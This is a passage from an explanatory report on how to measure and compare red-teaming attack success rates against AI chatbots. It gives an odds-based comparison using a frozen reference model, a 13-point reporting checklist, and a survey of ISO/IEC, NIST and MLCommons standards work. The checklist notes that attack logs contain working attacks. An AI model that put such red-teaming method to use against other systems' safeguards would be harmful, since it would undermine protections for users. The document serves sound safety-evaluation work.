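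- *One scale is not enough.* A model may be good at refusing harmful requests but poor at spotting risks in ordinary ones, so a single shift cannot line up both abilities.

Open-ended campaigns have no shared test items, but their results can be compared if both groups of testers also attack the same frozen model. Suppose group 1 succeeds 40 per cent of the time against the frozen model and 20 per cent against chatbot A, while group 2 succeeds 60 per cent of the time against the frozen model and 30 per cent against chatbot B. Chatbot A has the lower raw rate, but group 2 appears more skilled, so it is better to compare each group's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on its chatbot with its odds on the frozen model. Group 1's odds are 2.7 times lower on chatbot A than on the frozen model, and group 2's are 3.5 times lower on chatbot B, so chatbot B is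 probably safer. This assumes that neither group was unusually good at attacking the frozen model in particular, and it works best with several frozen models.

### A reporting checklist

Researchers can make these comparisons possible by publishing the details in the checklist below. Kaur notes that an observed failure rate depends on the model, the way testers provoke failures, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same. The checklist combines recommendations from Chouldechova, Nguyen, Maple and their colleagues with the information required for the calculations above.

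1. **Claim:** the exact quantity that the rate estimates, in one sentence.
2. **System:** its version and test dates, hidden instructions, filters, randomness settings and maximum reply length.
3. **Goals:** where the requests came from, how the team selected them, and whether complying with each would really break the stated rule.
4. **Attackers:** their skills, their access to the system, and any model on which they developed the attacks.
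5. **Effort:** tries per goal, messages per try, the stopping rule, and the hours, computing power and extra models used.
6. **Success:** the written rule and any score threshold.
7. **Judge:** its version and instructions, how the team chose which replies it saw, and its error rates for each system and type of attack.
8. **Counts:** numbers of successes and trials, both per attempt and per goal, with results for different numbers of tries.
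9. **Baseline:** results for plain requests with as many tries as the attacks had.
10. **Uncertainty:** an interval that allows for related prompts and testers, and the variation between complete repeat runs.
11. **Exclusions:** every attack, tester or result left out, and the reason.
12. **Links:** any items, judges or frozen models shared with another study.
13. **Log:** one row per attempt, with codes for the goal, tester, attack and settings, along with the full exchange and the verdict.

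The log is the most valuable entry because other researchers can use it to recalculate most of the counts with their own methods. It is also the most dangerous to publish because it contains working attacks. A team can publish the codes and verdicts, which are enough for the calculation with four conversations per drug, and share the text only with approved researchers.

The same list can be used for open-ended campaigns, but some answers will be "the tester decided". Those answers are still useful because they let readers know not to treat the rate as a property of the system.

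### The state of standards

No international standard requires such a checklist for red-teaming. In November 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published a general specification, TS 42119-2, which applies existing software-testing standards to AI. The part on red-teaming, 42119-7, is still in development. ISO/IEC says it will include procedures for documenting and reporting findings, so it could cover much of the checklist.

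A newer project, 42119-8, deals with systems that turn text prompts into text replies. ISO/IEC lists it as under development, with a working-group draft. It will cover red-teaming, analysis of results and good documentation practice. Singapore proposed it, and *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG, gives more reproducible and comparable results as one of the project's aims.

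In the United States, NIST published its *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* on 18 September 2026. The manual sets out the parts of an evaluation in the style of the ARIA pilot, which combined fixed prompts, red-teaming and ordinary use. NIST has also sought comments on a broader framework called TEVV-Athlon, which the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026) describes as a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own risks and aims. Both are mainly planning tools. Two organisations could follow either one carefully and still produce rates that should not be compared, because each would choose different goals and conditions. NIST is separately preparing a "zero draft", an early text intended to inform formal standards. In its call for comments on the outline, NIST said the draft should fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing.

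MLCommons comes closest to a shared test, since it runs the same requests, attacks and judge on every system in a release. For version 1.1 it plans more attacks, a broader choice of models and a larger set of human labels. Those changes should improve the benchmark but will make its results harder to compare with version 1.0, unless MLCommons also runs some of the old items and models unchanged.

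MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on them. Approved auditors can inspect the evidence, but other researchers cannot rerun the test. MLCommons has contributed to the discussions on ISO/IEC 42119-8 about how much of a benchmark its makers should disclose.
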